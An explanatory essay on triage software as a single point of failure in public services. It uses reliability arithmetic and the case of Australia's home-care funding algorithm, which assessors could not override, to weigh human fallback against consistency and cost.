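# AI as the only triage in public services, and what happens without a human fallback

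## What AI triage is and when it becomes a single point of failure

Triage is the practice of sorting people by urgency or need to decide who gets help, how soon and from whom. Most people know the word from hospitals, but many public services do it. An ambulance control room ranks calls, a housing office ranks applicants, and a home-care agency works out how many hours of help an older person should get. They sort because more people ask for help than staff can serve at once. Longo (2026) adds in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of rescue technology, that triage is never purely technical because it distributes chances of survival and relief among people under uncertainty.

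In AI triage, software does some or all of the sorting. The software may be a machine-learning model trained on records of past cases, or a fixed set of rules that clinicians or officials wrote. Often it only advises, and a member of staff decides. AI triage becomes hazardous when the software sorts alone and nobody can overrule it, bypass it or take over from it.

### Two errors and one threshold

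Suppose a public health phone line uses software to turn callers' answers about their symptoms into a score from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores 50 or more gets a call from a nurse within the hour, and everyone else gets a text message with self-care advice. A man having a heart attack describes it as bad indigestion and scores 35. This is under-triage, which means rating a person as less urgent or less needy than they are. A woman with a pulled muscle describes it as chest pain and scores 70. This is over-triage, the opposite error, and it mostly harms other people, because the nurse talking to her is unavailable to callers like him.

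The manager of the line can move the threshold, but the scores of urgent and non-urgent callers overlap, so missing fewer urgent callers means more false alarms, and vice versa. In an invented example, 100,000 people use the line in a year and 2,000 of them are urgent. At a threshold of 50, the system misses 5% of the urgent callers, which is 100 people, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 98,000, which is 9,800. Lowering the threshold to 40 reduces the misses to 2%, or 40 people, but doubles the false alarms to 19,600. The service finds 60 more urgent callers, but nurses have to make 9,800 extra calls, about 163 for each additional urgent caller found. The service can reduce both errors together only with better information, such as the answer to a further question or a test result. Without it, whoever sets the threshold is choosing, knowingly or not, how many missed people to accept for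 the nurse hours available.

A single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of errors a triage system makes. Software that rated all of the 100,000 callers as non-urgent would be right 98% of the time but would miss everyone who needed urgent help. Longo therefore wants evaluations of remote triage to count missed detections, unusable readings and reversals of priority as well as overall accuracy. In one drone experiment that Longo cites, the method for estimating heart rate failed in a third of the recordings, although its overall error of 14.3 beats per minute might seem tolerable for a first sort.

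### Parts in series and parts in parallel

A single point of failure is a part whose failure makes the whole service fail because nothing else does its job. The idea comes from reliability engineering, the study of how equipment fails and what else fails as a result. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1629A*, a 1980 standard for analysing the possible failures of military equipment, defines a "single failure point" as an item whose failure would make the system fail and is not compensated for by redundancy (a second part that can do the same job) or an alternative operating procedure.

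For public services the second condition matters more. All triage software makes some errors, and each error means the service has failed the person affected. Whether the software is a single point of failure depends on the safeguards around it. The same scoring tool can be a single point of failure in an office where no one may change a score, but not in one where a duty nurse may.

NENA's *Single Point of Failure*, a glossary entry from the association for North America's emergency-call services, uses a different test, in which the failure must take down more than half of the total system. That suits a power supply or a telephone switch, but a triage system that turned away 5% of urgent callers every day would not count as a single point of failure. The military definition fits triage better, provided that "failure" includes giving a wrong answer as well as ceasing to work.

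How much a second part helps depends on how it connects to the first. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, in the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the basic models. Parts are in series when the system fails as soon as any one of them fails, and their reliabilities then multiply. Two steps in series that each work 95% of the time both work 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the time, so the system fails nearly 10% of the time. Parts are in parallel when the system works as long as one of them works, and their chances of failure then multiply. With the same two steps in parallel, the system fails 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time.

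A human reviewer can work in series or in parallel with the software, a difference that the phrase "human oversight" tends to obscure. Suppose the nurse on the phone line reviews only callers whom the software has flagged as urgent, and removes those she thinks are not. She is then in series with the software, because both must judge a caller urgent for an emergency to be caught. If she wrongly removes 10% of the 1,900 urgent callers who reach her, she adds 190 missed emergencies to the software's 100, for a total of 290. Her review may well reduce over-triage, but it makes under-triage worse.

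To be a parallel check on the software, she must see the callers it rated non-urgent and be able to raise their priority. In the figures above, the software rated 88,300 callers non-urgent, and 100 of them, or about one in 883, are actually urgent.

NIST's handbook also describes a standby arrangement, in which the second part stays off until the first one fails. In its example, an unmanned space probe has a computer that lasts 30 months on average. The probe has a 45% chance of completing a two-year mission with one computer and an 81% chance with an identical spare. The 81% figure assumes a switch that starts the spare at the right moment. In a public service, the spare is usually a group of staff with paper forms, and switching to them depends on someone noticing that something has gone wrong.

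*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) divides 55 aerospace incidents between 1962 and 2023 into those where software produced no output and those where it produced erroneous output. Prokop points out that a crash is easier to detect because a watchdog timer can raise an alarm when the computer stops responding. The timer would not catch a triage score of 35 that should have been 80. In *HR-31*, its software handbook page on single failures, NASA tells designers to allow for software that performs wrongly at a critical moment as well as software that quits.

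### Four safeguards that can be missing

Human fallback means any arrangement that lets a person decide, check or take over when the system is down or gives a wrong or low-confidence result. There are four distinct kinds, and a service can have one without the others.

| Safeguard | Who uses it, and when | On the phone line, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Staff, before the result takes effect | A nurse who hears a caller gasping for breath has to let the low score stand |
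| Route to a person | The person seeking help, when the result or the questions seem wrong | A caller whose symptoms fit none of the questions can only answer them again |
| Backup | Staff, while the system is down | Callers wait in order of arrival, or get no answer |
| Independent check of past results | Auditors or clinicians, weeks or months later | The same kind of caller goes on getting the same wrong score |

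Overrides, escalation and backup plans cannot replace one another. An override works only if a member of staff sees the case in time and the rules let them act on what they see. Australia's home-care algorithm did not meet the second condition, because assessors could not override it. Escalation, meaning a route to a person, depends on the caller suspecting that the rating is wrong, and a man who wrongly believes he has indigestion will not ask for a nurse. A backup plan for outages, however well rehearsed, does not help when the system is running but wrong.

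The independent check is the only one of the four that could show the manager whether the miss rate is 5% or 15%. But it comes too late for anyone the system has already turned away, and it is hard to do because services tend to record outcomes only for the people they let through (the problem of selective labels).

Two more terms from the Department of Defense standard help show why the check matters. A "compensating provision" is an action an operator can take to cancel or soften a failure. An "undetectable failure" is one that no detection method brings to the operator's attention. Overrides and backups are compensating provisions, and staff use them when they know something is wrong. When a caller gets a low score and a text message about antacids, the failure is close to undetectable, at least until the ambulance is on its way.

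The four safeguards can also be in place but fail when needed because they depend on the system they are meant to guard against. NASA describes a crew member trying to take manual control through the same software that is malfunctioning. The override may fail along with the automation. In an office, an override button inside the triage application is unavailable when the application goes down.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

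Discussions of oversight usually classify it by when a person steps in. A human in the loop approves each case before the result takes effect. On the phone line, a nurse confirms every score before the text message goes out. A human on the loop watches the system work and intervenes when something looks wrong. With 100,000 calls a year, a supervisor watches about 270 results a day go by on a screen. Review happens after the result has taken effect, usually because the person affected asked for it.

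Each position is suited to catching different errors. Someone on the loop may notice that urgent ratings have halved since Tuesday's software update, but is unlikely to spot one wrong score among the day's 270. Someone in the loop could spot it, but has to read every case. Review can correct a housing application that an office ranked too low, if the reviewer reaches it before the flat goes to another family. When a heart attack is ranked too low, review comes too late to help the patient and can only establish what happened.

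Longo argues that having a human in the loop is not enough. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, Longo lists what effective oversight requires: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A nurse who sees only a score and a button marked "approve" has at most the first of these. Longo also describes how such a system's log can mislead an investigator. It records that an operator approved a category but not how uncertain the category was, so the operator gets the blame.

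### When the checker shares the system's blind spot

NIST states that the multiplication for parts in parallel assumes the parts fail independently. The phone line example, again with illustrative figures, shows what happens when they do not.

If 2,000 of 100,000 people are urgent cases and the system misses 5% of them, it misses 100 people. Suppose the service adds a second checker who reviews everyone the system rated non-urgent and can raise the rating. This checker misses 40% of urgent cases. If those misses are unrelated to the system's, both will miss 40 of the 100. Parallel arrangements are attractive because even a mediocre checker can reduce missed emergencies, in this case by 60%.

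Now suppose that 30% of the system's misses come from information that the checker shares. The caller gave the wrong age, say, or a transcript dropped the word "arm", and the checker works from the same age and the same transcript. Those 30 people look non-urgent to both, and the checker catches none of them. Of the other 70 the checker misses 40%, as before, which makes 28. The residue is 30 + 28 = 58 people. As a share of all urgent callers:

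0.05 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.029, or 2.9%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault that defeats two safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can undo the effect of redundancy, which is the whole reason for paying for a second part. The sum above is a version of the beta-factor model, where beta (β) stands for the share of failures that have a common cause. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, it became the de facto model because IEC 61508, an international safety standard, considers it. For N identical parts, each with a chance q of failing, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

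βq + (1 − β)q^N

The first term covers a shared fault, which disables everything, and the second covers N separate faults happening together. When the system and its checker differ in quality, the checker's own miss rate r replaces the second q, and the formula becomes q × (β + (1 − β) × r). Setting q = 0.05, β = 0.3 and r = 0.4 gives the 2.9%.

Nothing the checker does reduces the first term. Even with a checker who misses none of the 70, the phone line would still leave 30 people without help. More training or a third checker with the same transcript would not lower that number. To lower it, the service has to give the checker information the system did not have, for instance by having the nurse ring the caller and listen.

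Even a small β greatly raises the chance that all the layers of a many-layered design fail together. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on keeping data centres running, gives the example of ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, it rises to 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always defeats every component, while the notes mention that it sometimes defeats only some. In the phone-line example, the checker would then rescue a few of the 30, and the residue would be somewhere between 40 and 58.

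Using a second piece of software as the checker does not avoid the problem. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) discuss layered safeguards for language models, where designers estimate the overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of successive filters. This estimate is too low when the layers come from the same family of models, because an input that gets past one gets past the next, or when none of them can parse the language in which a person writes. They still regard the multiplication as the right place to start, because it shows which failures only one control guards against.

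Human checkers add another source of dependence, unrelated to data. A checker who has already seen the score may look less hard for evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. In that case the 40% is partly a product of the system, and β is larger than the shared records alone would suggest.

### Why simple rules carry the same hazard

The arithmetic is the same however the software arrives at its score. A committee's two-page points table and a neural network both have a miss rate, and either is a single point of failure if staff cannot override its result.

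Both repeat the same mistakes. Thirty nurses who sort callers by judgement make many mistakes, but different ones, so a caller whom one nurse underrates may do better by ringing back and reaching another. A rule that gives too few points for breathlessness does so for every breathless caller in the country, including those who ring back. Adding more copies of the rule doesn't help. NASA (2022) likewise notes in training material that redundant flight computers all run the same software, so a software failure would normally affect all of them in the same way at the same time.

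An outsider can read a written rule and find the missing points for breathlessness, whereas an equivalent flaw in a learned model may come to light only through testing. This helps auditors but does little for someone calling now. Fixed rules also settle questions of priority well before any supervisor arrives. The Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for sorting casualties from a drone, considers major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life, in that order. Longo observes that this order already contains judgements about who comes first. The protocol does include a separate "violet" category for people whose death nobody can ethically declare from a distance. A points table with no such category has to score every caller, including those it wasn't designed for.

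## Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors could not override

A largely rule-based algorithm now sets how much home care older Australians get. Support at Home, a national programme, began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. It subsidises nursing, showering, cleaning and similar help for people who want to stay in their own homes. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant, but the algorithm turns the assessor's answers into a funding level. An assessor who thinks the level is too low is not allowed to change it.

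Much of what is known about the system comes from emails, briefing notes and a consultants' report that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released in 2026 under freedom of information law.

### From an interview to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is the digital form that assessors fill in. The government introduced it on 1 July 2024 to help assessors collect more complete information, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New tool to improve aged care assessments*. The form contains 11 clinically validated questionnaires and physical tests that clinicians also use elsewhere, including the Geriatric Depression Scale and the de Morton Mobility Index. Assessors use only those the case calls for, so few applicants are likely to go through all 11.

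The classification algorithm processes the completed form in three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

In an invented example, two women cannot shower without help. They look alike in the first layer. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, so they differ in the second. If the woman without a daughter has another complication included in the formula, the third layer widens the gap.

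The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate programme for people with simpler needs, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support. A second algorithm puts Support at Home applicants into priority categories, which affect how long they wait. The system can therefore under-triage someone by giving them too little funding or too long a wait. Both algorithms start from the same interview, so one wrong answer could cause both problems.

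The department describes the IAT as a rule-based system, not AI. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), also refers to a "rules-based algorithm". This is accurate in that the formula is fixed and the same answers always give the same level. But an official explained in an October 2025 email that the third layer consists of regression equations. Regression is a statistical method for fitting weights to past data, so part of the formula comes from records of earlier assessments rather than directly from clinical judgement.

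### How assessors lost the override

In early 2025 the department's guidance still said assessors would be able to override the algorithm. Under section 78 of the new Act, an official called an assessment delegate decides each applicant's level, following the criteria for each level in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department later concluded, based on what it called clear legal guidance, that delegates could not approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produced.

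Legally, then, a person makes each of these decisions. But the delegate's role is minimal, like that of the nurse whose screen offers only a score and an "approve" button.

On 14 October 2025, officials were still finalising what they would say about the override. They planned to tell the organisations that employ assessors on 31 October, one day before the change, by email and in scripted phone calls, and to brief managers the following week. Aged Care Guide reports that officials' evidence at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question departments, showed that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

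The new edition of the assessors' manual allowed overrides in two situations. An assessor could recommend a short-term pathway, such as end-of-life care or restorative care, or could recommend residential care for someone who would not also receive ongoing home support. The department gave moving a person from level 3 to level 4 as an example of what assessors should not do. Oddly, assessors could override the algorithm to recommend a nursing home, but not to give the same person slightly more help at home.

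The software still had an override button. Assessors who pressed it had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with their employers as part of managing the contracts, though gently at first. The obstacle to overriding was legal and contractual, so anyone who inspected only the software would have concluded that assessors could overrule the algorithm.

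The department prepared answers to questions it expected from assessors. One question was how anyone would know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The department's answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the form. Assessors can then use their judgement on the form but not on the result, which works as long as the form has a question for whatever they have noticed. Staff were to say no if asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, and to suggest culturally appropriate instruments within the tool.

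The older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, could still ask the department to reconsider, in writing and within 28 days of receiving the decision. A delegate who found an error in the assessment had 42 days from the decision to request a correction. Neither remedy was much use to an assessor who had filled in the form correctly and still thought the level was wrong, because there was no error to correct and only the older person or their supporter could ask for a review.

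### What the 22,000 assessments tested

The government repeatedly cites the figure of 22,000 when defending the algorithm. It comes from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed the new form 22,002 times. The pilot was mainly meant to collect a large sample for refining the classification system. The department then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose, and the firm's report is among the department's released papers.

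Taylor Fry found that assessors had used two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3% of participants each, or fewer than about 660 people. The consultants thought that most participants had probably not met the criteria for using them. Very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. A study with a large total sample can therefore have little evidence about particular groups, including people with depression.

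The consultants also considered it prudent to run a classification system of this kind for a period without direct effects on funding before implementing it in full. This is called shadow running: a service runs the new system beside the existing process and compares the results before anyone's care depends on the new one. The consultants' opinion dealt mainly with a system that would operate alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, possibly with a person still making the final decision. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person. They had not reviewed the modelling either, and they urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

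So the pilot supplied material for building the formula but did not test it. A test would compare the algorithm's levels with those that experienced assessors chose independently, or with the care people turned out to need. Aged Care Insite published a critique stating that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict actual services and outcomes. According to Aged Care Guide, it emerged at Senate estimates that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. The department's claim of 22,000 trials and the critics' claim of none can both be true if the department means trials of the questions and the critics mean trials of the formula.

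The department has since used a larger set of assessments, more than 200,000 from 2024–25, to revise the algorithm. All of them took place before assessors lost the power to override it.

The critique in Aged Care Insite adds that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that these compound. If each instrument gave a wrong reading 5% of the time, independently of the others, a person who took all 11 would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.95^11) of at least one wrong reading, and a person who took three would have a 14% chance. These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the danger to the final result, since a wrong reading may be too small to change the level and two errors can cancel out. Still, validating each instrument separately does not validate the formula that combines them.

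### What 989 requests for review can show

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. It had finalised 606 of them. The first four rows below show the outcomes reported by Aged Care Guide, and the fifth is the remainder.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
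| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| None of these categories | 65 | 11% |

Based on this table, reviewers changed 22% of the decisions in finalised requests, or 59% of the 224 that they either affirmed or changed. Neither percentage measures how often the algorithm is wrong, because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample of the people it has rated. They have a reason to think their level is too low, and they have either the energy to write to a government department within 28 days or a relative who will do it for them. A person with dementia who lives alone may be the least likely to ask for a review, even though they may have the most to gain from it.

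The sample includes almost no cases of over-triage, since hardly anyone complains of receiving too much care. It also provides little information about the 383 requests still open in June.

The department's own reviewers did not let the original decision stand in at least 132 cases. The reviewers presumably had to apply the same section of the Rules as the delegates. If so, they could correct an answer on the form and have the level recalculated, but they could not reject the formula's result because they disagreed with it. Some of the 132 cases may therefore reflect mistakes in the interview, and some of the 92 affirmed decisions may be ones where the formula was applied correctly and the person still got too little help.

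The withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment in the meantime and others may have given up or died. The rule that only the older person or a registered supporter can apply probably explains some of the 102 without standing. A son who wrote on his mother's behalf without registering first would fall into this group even if her case was strong.

If the department's figure of 200,000 assessments for 2024–25 is right, fewer than one in 1,000 led to a request for review that year. The 989 would be about one in 200 of the same total, but that comparison is rough because the two periods differ in length and the programme had changed. The nearly sixfold rise could reflect worse decisions, more publicity, or the loss of the override, since disagreements that an assessor might once have settled during the assessment now had to become formal disputes.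 To find the actual error rate, the department would have to draw a random sample of cases and have assessors rate them without seeing the algorithm's result.

### Motor neurone disease and long waits

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement, so people with it progressively lose the ability to walk, speak, swallow and breathe, sometimes within months. Those who develop it at 65 or later generally have to rely on aged care, because Australia's disability insurance scheme does not accept new applicants of that age.

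In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), the patients' organisation MND Australia called for human override of the algorithm and priority for people with motor neurone disease. Its chief executive, Clare Sullivan, said the system was harming them and worried that an inquiry into complaints would overlook the algorithm itself.

The three layers suggest why this disease would be difficult for the formula. The first two describe a person's abilities and help at the time of the interview. Someone diagnosed in March may still dress and cook, with a husband who does the rest, but need a hoist and overnight care by September. Unless the third layer or the priority algorithm gives enough weight to the expected decline, the system will rate that person much like someone with a stiff hip. An assessor who knows the diagnosis can foresee the mistake but is not allowed to override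 the result. A patients' organisation hears mostly from people the system has served badly, so its evidence cannot show how common such cases are, but it does identify a group for whom an assessor's objection would often be justified.

SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that a man died after receiving a low priority rating. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), published a day later, described a 91-year-old from Melbourne, possibly the same man, who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. The article also mentioned people in their nineties whom the system had rated as able to wait a year.

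A death on a waiting list does not prove that the rating was wrong, because some people aged 91 die within ten months however well a service ranks them. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* quotes the television programme Four Corners as finding that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. The lack of an override cannot have caused those deaths, because that year ended four months before the override rules changed. The deaths are evidence of a shortage of care and of how much depends on the order of the queue.

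The petition's author also describes a partner with a brain tumour who went from level 3 of four under the old programme to level 3 of eight under the new one, with much less support. This is one family's account, but it shows how a reassessment can reduce someone's care without any clinician deciding that they need less.

### The government's defence

The government's main argument is consistency. According to talking points in the department's papers, officials were to explain that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding. This is a serious advantage, because assessors differ in how generous they are. An override lets those differences back in and may also favour families who know how to press their case.

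The second part of the defence concerns money. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the department's position that funding is limited and that standardisation allocates it consistently and equitably. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. If assessors mostly used an override to raise levels, and the budget stayed the same, other people would wait longer or receive less. Few of the critics discuss this drawback of over-triage.

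But consistency only helps if the formula is about right. If it gives too little weight to a failing memory, it will consistently underfund people with that problem. The critique in Aged Care Insite warns that the algorithm's funding may be systematically lower than what experts would choose, especially for people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. The Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) went further, citing the Four Corners investigation as revealing that the tool was designed to under-assess need and priority. A party campaigning against the tool is a weak source for its designers' intentions, but data could show whether funding levels are too low on average, whatever the designers intended.

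Allowing overrides would also produce some of that data. If assessors had to record a reason for each override, and a thousand of them gave the same reason, the department would know which part of the formula to examine. It could allow limited overrides and control the cost by requiring a second signature or capping how far an assessor could move the level.

### Parliament, the Ombudsman and the review route

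On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", an allusion to Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In a radio interview in March, Rae presented the changes as part of a generational reform meant to give every Australian access to safe and dignified care (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*).

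In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened a formal investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

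In June the government began a rapid review of the algorithm and changed how errors in assessments could be corrected, which HelloCare judged inadequate. It made a further concession at the start of July, but SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that critics remained angry. The providers' association Ageing Australia, however, welcomed a plan to give the final say on assessments to the System Governor, an office held by the head of the department, because this would put a person back into the process.

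Meanwhile the opposition's health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, had introduced a bill to restore human override for aged care needs assessments. The Greens co-sponsored it, and by mid-August the Senate had passed it against the government's wishes. The vote did not give assessors any new power, because a bill must also pass the House of Representatives and receive royal assent to become law. The petition states that the government was blocking it in the House. In late October the Ombudsman still said the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

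The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Almost a year earlier, one of its officials had written that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a "black box" model. The official also noted that the Rules set out the first two layers but omitted the regression equations in the third. The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box" unless the department was more open about it. The official meant that a person with the formula could follow the calculation, while the Ombudsman was concerned that the public lacked the information to do so. EconoTimes reports that even after the October release, the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outsiders would be able to reproduce an applicant's result.

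In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also identified two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry that the department had not met. One concerned explanations, review and access to algorithms, and the other concerned a body to audit automated decisions. The department cited its trials and its 200,000 assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

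However, the investigation's finding concerns only how the department ran the system. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Someone who believes the formula is accurate could accept the whole finding and still object to the lack of an override, since even an accurate formula will be wrong about some people.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. A month later, a Senate committee's interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged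 Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation, and referred to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much that route helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. A man with motor neurone disease may well qualify, but a widow whose level is one step too low simply because the form left out a question may not, and there could be many more people like her. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, the delegate handling her case could correct the level before she received it.

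The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. Until Parliament changes the law, delegates must keep approving the level the algorithm gives.

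## The case for letting the system sort alone

Australia's government defends its home-care algorithm mainly on grounds of consistency. Supporters of letting software sort alone argue more broadly that the staff it would replace are hard to reach, disagree with one another, and can be swayed by a confident patient. In their view, if the software makes fewer mistakes than staff do, handing cases back to people makes the service worse.

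### Waiting is also a way of sorting

General practitioners (GPs) are the family doctors of England's National Health Service (NHS). Their practices are known for the "8am rush", when patients ring at opening time to compete for that day's appointments. The phone queue sorts patients by when they rang and how long they can hold. A bus driver with chest pain who starts work at 8.15 can miss out on an appointment that goes to a retired man with a sore throat. No clinician chose that order, and nobody records the driver's missed appointment as a triage error.

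Practices can shorten waits by changing how they handle requests. A GP quoted in NHS England's *West Midlands GP practices improve access by embracing technology and increasing appointments* (2025) said the average wait on his practice's phone line fell from 48 minutes to 6 after it installed new phones and adopted "total triage", which means assessing every request before offering an appointment. But someone has to assess those requests, and Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues report in *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) that English practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, about three times the 2.7 million they had received in the same month two years earlier. NHS England has said it needs AI triage because there isn't enough money to meet demand by other means, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*.

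On the phone line from the earlier example, a less accurate sorter could still leave fewer people without help. Suppose that nurses answer every call and miss 2% of the urgent callers they speak to, but 8% of callers hang up before a nurse is free. Of 2,000 urgent callers, 160 hang up and the nurses miss 37 of the rest, so 197 get no help. Software that answers at once and misses 5% leaves 100 without help. This comparison overstates the harm from hang-ups because it assumes that none of those callers find help elsewhere. Even so, a fair test compares the software with the service people actually get, including the unanswered calls.

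The argument so far supports using software, but a service could do that and still let callers ask for a nurse. The objection is that these requests would use up the time the software saved. If 20% of the 88,300 callers rated non-urgent asked for a nurse, nurses would have 17,660 more calls to make. If those callers were no more likely to be urgent than the others, nurses would find 20 of the 100 missed emergencies, or one per 883 calls. They found one per 163 calls when the threshold was lowered from 50 to 40, so a manager with spare nurse hours would do better to lower the threshold.

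This reply fails if callers who ask for a nurse are more than about five times as likely to be urgent as the average caller rated non-urgent. They may well be, because someone who feels much worse than his text message implies has information that the software lacks. The figures in the argument from delay don't show whether this is true, but a service could find out by recording who asks.

### Formulas against clinicians

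The claim that a rule can beat an expert is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgment with formulas that combine information about a person using fixed weights. The studies covered questions such as who would do well in training or return to prison, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

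*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65, and clearly worse in 8. Formulas kept their advantage over experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data.

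Part of the case is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts at 10am and at 4am. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, note that the accuracy of emergency triage varies with the clinician's experience and mental load and with the complexity of the case. Patients have no control over the clinician's experience or mental load. Discretion can also favour articulate patients. A retired lawyer may describe the same pain more persuasively than someone with little English, and a fixed set of tick-box questions leaves less room for persuasion.

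Meehl also recognized that an observer may know something important that a formula leaves out. If a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema most Friday nights, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg, the observer should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that clinicians would see such exceptions too often.

Letting staff override a formula can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and staff override 150 of them. Each override either corrects a wrong result or spoils a right one, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of those 150 results were wrong. Staff who chose them at random would, on average, correct 30 and spoil 120, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 71%.

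But that calculation counts every error equally, and some triage errors do much more harm than others. A manager who would pay for 163 nurse calls to find one more urgent caller should welcome a nurse who raises low scores, even if only one in 163 of those callers proves urgent and the nurse is wrong more than 99% of the time. Overrides that lower a score need to be right far more often. The research on formulas is therefore a good reason to restrict overrides, but it only weakly supports forbidding nurses from raising scores.

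Meehl's comparison was also about combining information that someone had already gathered. In Australia's home-care system, a trained assessor still gathers it. Software that questions patients directly both gathers and combines the information, and a formula cannot weigh a symptom that nobody asked about.

### What the accuracy studies measured

The most striking recent results concern diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's earlier paper on the system, describes a test that uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, and a "gatekeeper" model reveals each further finding only on request.

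Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of complex cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% against 47%. *Science* published the results in October 2026. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Syzov (2026) in InternetUA's *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in complex cases*. Syzov adds that hospitals normally give complex cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not include. No clinician took part in the AI's decisions, and no patient depended on them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

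These are large gains in diagnosis, which is a different task from triage. A triage system has to recognise that a man with chest pain cannot wait, often before anyone knows the cause. Naming a rare disease after a dozen tests takes a different skill.

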